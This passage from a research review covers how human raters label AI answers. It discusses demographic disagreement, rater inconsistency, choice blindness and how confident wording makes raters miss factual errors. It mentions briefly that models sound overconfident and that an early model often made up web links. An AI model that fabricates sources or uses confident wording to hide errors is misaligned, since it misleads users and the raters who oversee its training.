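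Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion in *Learning Who Disagrees* that seems to conflict with this. Their model, DiADEM, learns a weight for each demographic category based on how much it helps predict who will disagree and about what. Race and age received the highest weights on both DICES and a dataset about political offense. On DICES, the model's predictions of disagreement correlated with the actual disagreement at 0.75. The researchers conclude that systems need to represent who the annotators are as well as what they label.

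The two teams' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured different things. A model can predict that a conversation about religion will divide 104 raters without being able to predict which side each rater will take. Much of the information needed to predict disagreement is in the conversation itself. A high weight for race also means only that race improves predictions more than the other categories do, and all of them may help little.

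DiADEM's weights may also reflect how well traits identify individual raters. DICES has only two white millennials, for instance, so race and age together almost identify them. This could explain why age ranks high in DiADEM although Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant effect of age among the same raters. If so, the race and age weights should be much less useful for predicting the labels of raters it wasn't trained on.

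### Why group differences and poor predictions are compatible

Suppose that some raters are strict about crude jokes and call 90% of them harmful, while others are lenient and call 10% harmful. In group A, 62.5% of people are strict. In group B, 37.5% are. Group A will then call 60% of the jokes harmful and group B 40%. With 1,000 people in each group, nobody would mistake this difference for chance. But someone who tries to predict one person's next label will do only slightly better by knowing the person's group:

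| What the predictor knows | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 50% |
| The person's group | 60% |
| One of the person's earlier labels | 82% |
| Three earlier labels, taking the majority | 88% |

In this example, group membership explains just 4% of the variation in labels, so it is a poor guide to how any one person will label. An earlier label from that person is more useful because it gives direct evidence of whether they are strict. Demographics can still matter a great deal for recruitment, because a developer who takes a majority vote from a large panel will usually label the jokes harmful if everyone on the panel comes from group A, and harmless if everyone comes from group B.

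Averages can also hide effects that appear only with certain content. In PluriHarms, race did not predict how high a person's ratings were overall, but it slightly changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) emphasizes how the rater's identity relates to the group the content concerns. A gay rater and a straight rater might agree about medical misinformation but disagree about a joke aimed at gay people, and a model that learns one overall effect of sexual orientation would miss that difference.

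*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) examines this question for hate speech and offensive language. Demographic information helped most when raters agreed in the training data but disagreed in the test data, when training examples were plentiful, and when the same kinds of people appeared in both sets. Cai and Zafarani's own model makes an initial prediction from the text, then selectively adjusts it using demographics. Xu, Derricks and colleagues, in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, also report especially strong results for a demographic model on datasets with high disagreement.

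A rater's earlier labels have their own disadvantage for studying unstated assumptions. They show that a person is strict about crude jokes, but not why. Orlikowski and colleagues note that their model learns how people label without making explicit what determines those labels.

### Testing the Malaysian result against chance

Age, race and gender can also be too broad to capture cultural differences in how people understand a question. Chua and colleagues found that several answers had majority support on 79% of prompts, and they attribute this to cultural differences in people's historical, religious or regional frames. They don't compare the 79% with what chance would produce, but readers could do so using the totals in the paper.

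Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, a rate of 0.649. Suppose that they had accepted every answer independently at that rate, whatever it said. An answer has majority support if at least two of its three raters accept it, which would happen with probability

q = 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ ≈ 0.717

The probability that at least two of the three answers to a prompt have majority support is then

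3q²(1 − q) + q³ ≈ 0.805

Chance would therefore produce about 86 such prompts, and the researchers found 85. A stricter threshold gives a similar result. All three raters accepted at least two of the same answers on 23 prompts, and chance would produce about 20.

Chua and colleagues considered whether some participants were accepting answers indiscriminately, and found that those who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority. But random acceptance would produce the same result. Once a participant accepts an answer, only one of the two other raters has to accept it to form a majority. At this acceptance rate, that happens 88% of the time, however many answers the participant accepts.

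Raters who choose thoughtfully can produce the same totals as raters who choose at random, so only their written justifications can tell them apart. The researchers describe four prompts in which the justifications supported an answer that a single-winner rule would discard. In one prompt, someone receives a traditional village proverb as a comment. All three raters accepted an answer with practical advice about the culture, and two also accepted an answer that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. That justification depends on cultural knowledge. In another prompt, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, two raters accepted an additional answer because it balanced principles with career obligations and offered realistic options. People in many countries could give that reason, so it is weak evidence of a specifically Malaysian frame.

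The question about Malaysia's independence is a clearer example. A person from Sabah or Sarawak, which joined with Malaya in 1963, may have a different date in mind from someone on the peninsula, which became independent in 1957. But the researchers use this question as an illustration, not as one of the four cases they support with votes and justifications.

Two features of the design make cultural frames harder to detect. The researchers assigned raters to prompts at random, so a prompt about Sabah may have had no rater from there. They also told three language models to agree, disagree or take a balanced position, but on sensitive prompts the answers often converged on cautious statements. A participant may therefore have accepted two answers because they were similar, rather than because the participant interpreted the question in two ways.

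Other evidence suggests that Malaysians do differ along these lines. The researchers cite a 2024 survey in which 73% of young Malays supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples), while 65% of young people in East Malaysia favored equal treatment. To connect such differences to ratings of AI answers, a study would need several raters from each region for every prompt. It could then test whether people from the same region accepted the same answers more often than they would by chance.

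### How the choice of raters changes the model

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 100 US participants, picked the model they rated highest on average, and checked how much other participants liked it. When the 100 were all men, they tended to pick a model that the rest of the population liked less than the one a representative sample would have picked. When they were all white, the choice suited the population as a whole slightly better, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

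Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on different groups' ratings. They used a model with no safety filtering to answer prompts about gender, then showed the answers to 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Although the researchers defined each quality, raters gave different scores in 85% of cases. On the five-point scale, this includes raters who chose neighboring points.

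Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher on that measure than liberals did. In the type of regression the researchers used, such percentages normally describe differences in odds. If so, when half of women rate an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of comparable men would. Agreement on toxicity within each group was modest, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44.

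The researchers then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Emotional awareness improved 5.0 percentage points more with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.7 points more with white participants' ratings than with Black participants'. Toxicity improved 3.4 points more with women's ratings than with men's. In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original answers more harshly produced the better result. The groups may therefore have wanted similar things but set different thresholds, a common source of disagreement in the relabelling study by Yeh and colleagues. The choice of test also affects the result, because a toxicity test has its own threshold, and models trained on ratings from people with the same threshold will score better on it.

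How the researchers handled the ratings had larger effects than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. A five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. Ali and colleagues attribute the 53% advantage to preserving disagreement, but keeping every rating also gives the model more to learn from. The 1,761 answers received 5,475 toxicity ratings, so a majority vote leaves less than a third as many labels.

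## Experiments on how raters judge honesty and what they believe about the model

Raters usually can't tell whether an answer is honest just by reading it. They have to check the facts or trust the answer, and trust depends on what they assume about the model. Researchers can test for these assumptions by changing one thing, such as an answer's tone, and seeing whether the ratings change.

### Three meanings of "honest"

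Raters may apply different standards of honesty to a model's claim that Paris has certainly been the capital of France since 987. One may call the claim honest if the date is right. Another may ask whether the model is sincere, meaning that the claim matches what the model internally treats as true. A third may ask whether the claim is calibrated, meaning that the model's evidence justifies the word "certainly".

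An answer can meet one of these standards and fail another. A lucky guess stated as a certainty is true but badly calibrated. A model that learned the wrong date from its training text may be sincere but wrong. In most of the experiments below, participants answered questions about truth. No experiment included questions about sincerity, which raters can't observe from the text.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

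Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, first examined which errors lower an answer's overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Including quality checks, the researchers collected 4,440 annotations.

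Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors had much less effect, as did inconsistency with the prompt, such as a summary that changes what the article reported. The researchers told only the error-marking group to look facts up, so the other group may have missed false claims rather than thought them harmless. The error-marking group also missed many factual errors, which would make these errors look less important in the analysis than they were.

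Raters' general impressions affected their factual judgments too. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

The second experiment used 1,500 new answers and 7,200 annotations. The models had hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

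| Hidden instruction | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The researchers' figures are rough because each is based on about 60 answers or fewer, and the researchers knew what they were testing. But nothing suggests that the assertive answers were more accurate. An answer's complexity had little effect on how many errors crowdworkers reported.

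The hidden instructions affected length and refusals as well as tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong, and models refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% normally. The measure of assertiveness was also broad. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and their ratings correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether raters like assertive answers or find good answers more assertive.

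### Why people trust a confident speaker

The raters seem to have assumed that a confident speaker knows the answer. This is often a reasonable assumption about people. Someone who says without hesitation that a shop closes at six has probably seen the sign, and people who are often confidently wrong lose their friends' trust. A rater who has always treated confidence as a sign of knowledge has little reason to mention it when explaining a label.

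The assertive tone in the experiment was a worthless cue because it came from an instruction, not from greater knowledge of the subject. Even without such instructions, a model's wording is an unreliable guide to its confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models use the same expressions of certainty or doubt at substantially different levels of internal confidence, depending on the kind of question. For example, "probably" may indicate a different level of confidence in an answer about history than in one about medicine.

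The cue can be informative, though. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) asked models to state their confidence and found that the stated confidence was related to accuracy, but biased. Readers also interpret words of doubt differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. Two raters who both want an answer's confidence to fit the evidence could therefore disagree about whether "possible" is too weak.

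If raters reward confident wording, as audits of Anthropic's early labels suggest, training may make that wording even less informative. Hosking and colleagues found tentative signs of this. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. But the two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

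### Later experiments on tone

The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found only three papers that directly tested an AI's expressed confidence. These papers had an average of 151 participants.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, changed tone more precisely than Hosking and colleagues had. They took a model's explanations of moral judgments about 400 illustrated scenarios and replaced individual words, for example changing "it may be" to "it is evident that". They also inserted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into some of the explanations. Each of 800 participants saw one explanation and decided whether it contained a factual or logical error.

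| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Park and colleagues describe the first column as the average detection rate for the three kinds of error. But those rates were 39%, 69% and 66%, which average 58%, so the column probably includes explanations without errors. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. Even so, the drop is good evidence that confident words alone make people report fewer errors.

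Tone had no significant effect on trust or agreement with the verdict. This may be partly because participants already had opinions about the moral question, whereas few people have an opinion about an obscure fact. A developer who asked only whether people trusted the system would have missed the effect of confident wording.

Expressions of doubt are most useful when they appear on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges from a puzzle game in which one player told another which piece to place. They judged whether the second player had placed the right piece. The second player had done so only 36% of the time. The last column shows how much higher they rated correct moves than wrong ones.

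| Message from the second player | How likely to be correct (0–100) | How confident it sounded (0–100) | Gap between correct and wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 77.6 | 85.5 | −0.1 |
| Described the piece | 67.3 | 85.7 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 56.1 | 58.5 | 27.7 |
| Self-hedged | 61.5 | 56.6 | 8.8 |

With generic messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Detailed messages helped, and hedged messages helped more. The self-hedged messages, an exploratory addition, sounded as doubtful as the hedged ones but were much less useful. The study measured judgments of truth, but it also allows a rough check of calibration. Even the hedged messages sounded more confident than an accuracy of 36% would justify.

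Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, seem to contradict these findings. They showed 115 people 15 examples of medical advice from a chatbot and found that accuracy affected trust far more than tone did. Inaccurate advice scored about two points lower on a seven-point scale. However, the tentative wording may have been too subtle to test the effect of tone. One "tentative" reply was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." Averaging the ratings that Denecke and Gabarron report for how confident each reply sounded gives this result:

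| | Accurate advice | Inaccurate advice |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Tentative wording | 5.3 | 4.1 |

Participants perceived accurate advice as confident, however the chatbot had phrased it. They may have recognized good advice and then described it as confident, rather than assuming that a confident speaker is knowledgeable. If Hosking and colleagues' raters did the same, part of the 0.68 correlation arose because better answers seemed more assertive. That wouldn't explain why raters reported fewer errors when the model was instructed to be assertive. The medical study also used a fixed order, had too few examples to test every combination of tone and accuracy within each health problem, and relied on its own researchers to decide which advice was accurate.

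People may also prefer a style of advice that doesn't help them judge correctly. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants evaluated claims with AI advice in several rhetorical styles. Their confidence rose with every style, even those that didn't improve accuracy. The style they liked best produced no reliable gain in accuracy, and the most helpful style ranked only in the middle for preference.

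### Fact-checking tools and expert raters

Giving raters a way to check a claim should reduce their reliance on tone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers, some with help from an AI fact-checker. The main test used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

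Raters who saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations from web pages became more accurate. On sentences where the fact-checker had reached the right verdict, they were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. Where its verdict was wrong, they did about as well as unaided raters. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters because they had shifted their trust from the answer to the fact-checker. Adding a confidence score didn't prevent this, although the scores for these sentences were low.

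By a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of unaided raters on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. A tool that helps new raters may therefore hinder experienced ones.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI judges with a fact-checking tool matched the correct labels for long factual answers more often than human annotators did. Without the tool, changing GPT-4o's prompt and the way the researchers extracted its verdict raised its agreement with those labels from 63% to 78%.

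People may find wrong answers more believable than right ones when the right answer is surprising and they have no way to check it. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones when they saw no sources or explanations. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so this result shouldn't apply to ordinary questions.

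Experts may notice faults that other people miss. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts judged advice for people whose abusers use technology to control or monitor them. Ordinary participants rated how confident they would be about following the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts had called perfect and the rest. But the experts called only 22 answers perfect, and the participants judged whether they could act on the advice, not whether it was true.

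### Beliefs about what the model can do

Raters may also have beliefs about the model's abilities that no single answer reveals. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that these beliefs affect which behavior they reward.

In the main example, a rater watches two videos of a self-driving car driving safely. In one, the car takes a short road along a cliff, and in the other, it takes a longer road away from the edge. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly has reason to choose the short road, while one who expects it to swerve occasionally should choose the long one.

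Suppose reaching the destination by the cliff road is worth 1 point, falling is worth −1, and taking the long road is worth 0. If the car will fall 10% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If it will fall 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A rater who believes the risk is 10% when it is 60% will train the car to take a road it can't handle, while a rater who makes the opposite mistake will train a capable car to take the long road.

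Dandekar and colleagues express this in a formula much like Bradley–Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(SA − SB)))

Here α is how consistently the rater chooses the better option. SA and SB are the sums of the "advantages" of the actions in each of the two videos. An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the car would do on average in that situation. The rater estimates this by imagining how the car will drive afterwards. An earlier model of preferences assumed that raters imagine perfect driving. With α at 1, a rater who expects a 10% chance of falling picks the cliff road 69% of the time, and one who expects a 60% chance picks it 45% of the time, even if both want the same thing from the car.

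To test whether beliefs affect choices, the researchers showed some participants a video of the car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both within the law. People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third group.

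The researchers started with 259 participants but analyzed only 46 per group, mostly because others failed attention checks. They also kept only the answers in which participants were extremely confident. Uncertain raters may respond differently, and a belief about the car might affect their answers most.

Watching a crash could also make people more cautious about driving in general. To check that the videos had changed beliefs about this particular car, the researchers asked participants which skills it still needed, and GPT-4 scored the replies for safety concerns. Scores were lower among those who had seen the crash. This shows that the video affected their view of the car, but a general fear of accidents could still explain their later choices.

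Raters may also bring beliefs about AI in general to a task. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels attributing a comment to a human, an AI or both biased people's judgments of its logic more than they biased language models' judgments.

### What raters ought to believe

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should hold whatever beliefs about the model lead training to produce the best model it can from the pairs they are judging. If the model can learn perfect behavior and there are unlimited labels without mistakes, raters should assume perfect performance. With limited data or a limited model, they may need to expect less, even though developers want perfect performance.

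Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove a limit on how much a mistaken belief can cost:

loss ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The loss is the drop in the trained model's expected total reward. δ is the largest error in the rater's estimate of an action's value, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each later step counts relative to the one before. If δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 5 points. The proof assumes that raters make no random errors and that the model learns each situation separately, but in language models a label on one prompt affects answers to others.

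The researchers also simulated raters training an agent to cross a grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated raters held different beliefs about how often this happened. The table shows the agent's average score after training.

| How often the agent moves at random | Raters assume it never does | Raters know the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
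| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the agent's error rate helped when the agent was very unreliable, but when the error rate was 10%, overly optimistic raters produced a better agent. The most useful belief is therefore not always the accurate one. It depends on how the training works, which a rater would rarely know, and the researchers present it as a theoretical standard that nobody needs to calculate.

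These experiments didn't test written answers, but the same problem could arise there. Suppose one answer gives an exact medication dose, which happens to be correct, and another tells the user to check the leaflet. A rater who judges honesty by whether the answer is true has no reason to mark the first one down. But if the trained model will often get other doses wrong, rewarding the exact answer could be dangerous, much like rewarding the cliff road. Anthropic's workers faced a similar choice when they rated answers with web links, because the model often made the links up.

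Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a model's known limitations and regularly showing them typical examples of its current behavior. The examples must include failures, because showing only successes would manipulate the raters. But under the theory, raters should judge by what the model could do after training, so examples from an early version might make them too cautious. The researchers suggest showing new examples as training proceeds.

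## Tests of whether raters stand by their own judgments

Better information about a model may change how raters judge its answers, but a label is a poor guide if the same rater would choose differently the next day. Preference datasets rarely include repeated judgments, so researchers have searched existing data for accidental repeats, asked a few raters to judge again some days later, and deceived raters about which answer they had chosen.

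### Scores for similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues, who proposed the four kinds of response, searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In both datasets, people gave scores on a scale of about 100 points. The researchers converted each prompt into an embedding and measured the similarity between prompts, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences within a rater.

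| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PluriHarms figure overstates inconsistency. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the researchers expected raters to score the two requests differently. In one, the first request was about how a school records grades, and the second was about what personal details it keeps. In 106 cases, raters scored the request that the researchers considered more harmful more than 15 points higher than the other. These cases count towards the 35.7%, even though the raters made the expected distinction.

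The other three pairs are a better test because they were judged equivalent, though by only one researcher. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to surface wording. But the rater may have read the second request as an engineering question, in which case the wording changed how the rater understood the request, not just the score.

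PRISM has a similar problem. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the two answers to the same prompt were different, so a rater can reasonably score them differently.

The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, but the rate for all pairs was 20%. A few raters with hundreds of consistent pairs could explain the gap, but the two figures probably come from different sets of pairs. In a robustness check with the same 0.9 threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues list 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, close to the 56% median.

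Most pairs in the larger set are probably different answers to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues showed PRISM participants answers from up to four models for each opening prompt, which allows up to six pairs of scores per conversation, or about 48,000 in total. If most pairs are of this kind, the 56% mostly reflects people who thought one model had answered better than another. It isn't good evidence that typical raters contradict themselves more than half the time.

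### The 44 repeated answers

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent pairs whose prompt, answer and model were identical. This left 44 cases, in which the ratings differed by an average of 35 points. In the most extreme case, a participant wrote "Hello", the model offered to help, and the participant rated the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another participant rated an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching both 89 and 15.

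The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified the greeting as a non-attitude. They classified a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54, as a constructed preference because a rater could see it as either balanced or evasive. The artifacts included one person's ratings of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words.

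These labels reflect the researchers' reading of the content, because nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes, and take this as evidence that the categories capture something real. But they used the type of content to help assign the categories, so the match was likely from the start. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently. They also selected only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases can't show how often people rate an identical answer consistently.

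The researchers describe the repeated scores as coming from different occasions, but some may have come from the same screen. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two answers from the same model, and these could be identical. Several of the examples only make sense in the middle of a conversation. In one, the participant thanked the model for its advice and the identical replies mentioned tips on investing money, an exchange the participant is unlikely to have had twice.

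If both copies of a response were on one screen, the different scores need another explanation. In four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe, one of the scores is exactly 50, even though the interface hid the numbers from participants. Some people may have scored one copy and left the other slider in the middle. The difference would then be a measurement artifact, which a better interface could fix.

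### Are inconsistent raters more lenient about harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half, and that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient, collecting more labels won't correct that bias.

This analysis uses a different measure of inconsistency. Language models sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater, and each theme in which that person had rated at least five requests, the researchers calculated:

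inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across all requests. The ratio doesn't measure whether a rater would repeat a score, because no one judges anything twice. A rater can also get a worse ratio by judging carefully. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests with different levels of harm, and a rater who gives a mild self-harm request 20 and a dangerous one 90 will have a higher ratio than someone who gives both 90.

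Raters who put nearly everything at the top of the scale have little room to vary. Dividing by each rater's own variance corrects for people who use a narrow range throughout, but it doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two people rate five self-harm requests and five harmless requests that belong to no harm theme:

| Rater | Self-harm requests | Harmless requests | Average score | Ratio for self-harm |
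|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Graded | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 30 | 0.23 |

The strict rater appears both harsher and more consistent, but neither rater has contradicted their own judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a test that rules out this explanation, such as excluding raters who often give scores at the top of the scale. Their correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm score may therefore partly reflect how people use the scale.

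The 18.6% also appears to be a mistake. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority's verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published percentage matches only the sum of the two counts, but the 11 changes came from removing the consistent raters. The abstract also presents 13.2 points as the effect of filtering, when it is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by about 6.6 points.

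Even a change of 11.3% matters if a developer uses the verdicts to decide what a model may answer. But most PluriHarms requests are borderline, so choosing a stricter half of the raters for any reason would probably reverse some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues do not establish whether filtering raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

### Asking again after three days

The small three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is simpler to interpret. The ten participants couldn't see their earlier choices, and they favored the same answer in 68% of the 75 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. If nobody had switched to a tie, that rate would fit people who pick their usual side 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

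These participants were judging answers to their own questions and didn't have to guess who was asking or why, so their inconsistency must have had other causes. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable for testing their reward model, so they tested it only on pairs in which someone had called one answer much better.

Developers could run such tests routinely. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in a later session. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random, but not to reliably distinguish a rater who makes the same choice 70% of the time from one who does so 80% of the time.

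### Choice blindness

In the tests above, raters didn't know what they had chosen before. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) told people what they had chosen, but sometimes lied. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched the outcome of their choice. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

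Wu recruited 50 people, who each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. After ten of the choices, a new page showed only one of the two answers, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one the person had rejected.

Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants reported none. Wu used language models to classify the written reasons, then checked the results by hand:

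| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that this wasn't the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the rejected answer now on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Forty-two of the reasons fit the answer the participant had rejected. For example, one participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and mentioned a detail that appeared only in that answer.

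But the 91% doesn't mean that nine in ten participants believed they had chosen the other answer. In 69 cases, participants wrote about the answer they had really picked, so they must have remembered some of it. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had reported none could describe the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. These nine may have realized only later, or suspected an error and not wanted to complain to someone who was paying them.

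Participants may also have had only weak preferences to remember. They agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, which is close to chance, so many of the pairs may have been hard to choose between. Wu didn't record how strongly people preferred the answers they chose. The experiment is good evidence that choice blindness occurs with AI answers, but it used only 50 crowdworkers and one dataset, and professional annotators might report more or fewer swaps.

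Wu argues that it makes no difference to training whether people fail to notice a swap or notice and stay silent, because the label is wrong in both cases. But real rating platforms record the original click without swapping answers, and this experiment didn't test whether participants would have made the same choice again.

To estimate how much damage wrong labels would do, Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's data and trained two small reward models on the altered data. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. Accuracy, the usual measure, barely changed when fewer labels were reversed, falling by less than one percentage point at 10%.

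Reversing the labels of the closest pairs did far more harm than reversing the same number of labels on clear pairs. This is worrying because people are least consistent about close calls. However, Wu reversed every label in the selected group, whereas a rater with no preference would get about half of them wrong.

### What a written reason is worth

When the 42 participants gave reasons that fit the answer they had rejected, those reasons can't have caused their choices. In a classic experiment that Wu cites, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choices by supposed differences between the pairs, and nobody mentioned position.

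People can therefore make up a convincing reason after choosing. A rater who picked the longer answer about Paris out of habit might say it was more informative, just as a rater who chose it for that reason would. This makes the written explanations in HelpSteer2 and Community Alignment weaker evidence of why raters chose as they did. The interviews that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend to learn how people interpret a criterion have the same weakness.

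The reasons raters give still contain some information. More than a third of the reasons written after a swap fit the original choice, even though the page showed a different answer. Explanations can also show which qualities raters consider acceptable reasons to prefer an answer. But testing whether a quality affects choices takes an experiment, like those on confident wording.

Raters' behavior may be more informative than their explanations. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), researchers recorded how people read pairs of answers and had them select a reason, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers at least twice, which the researchers interpret as indecision. The link between the selected reason and agreement was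 not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

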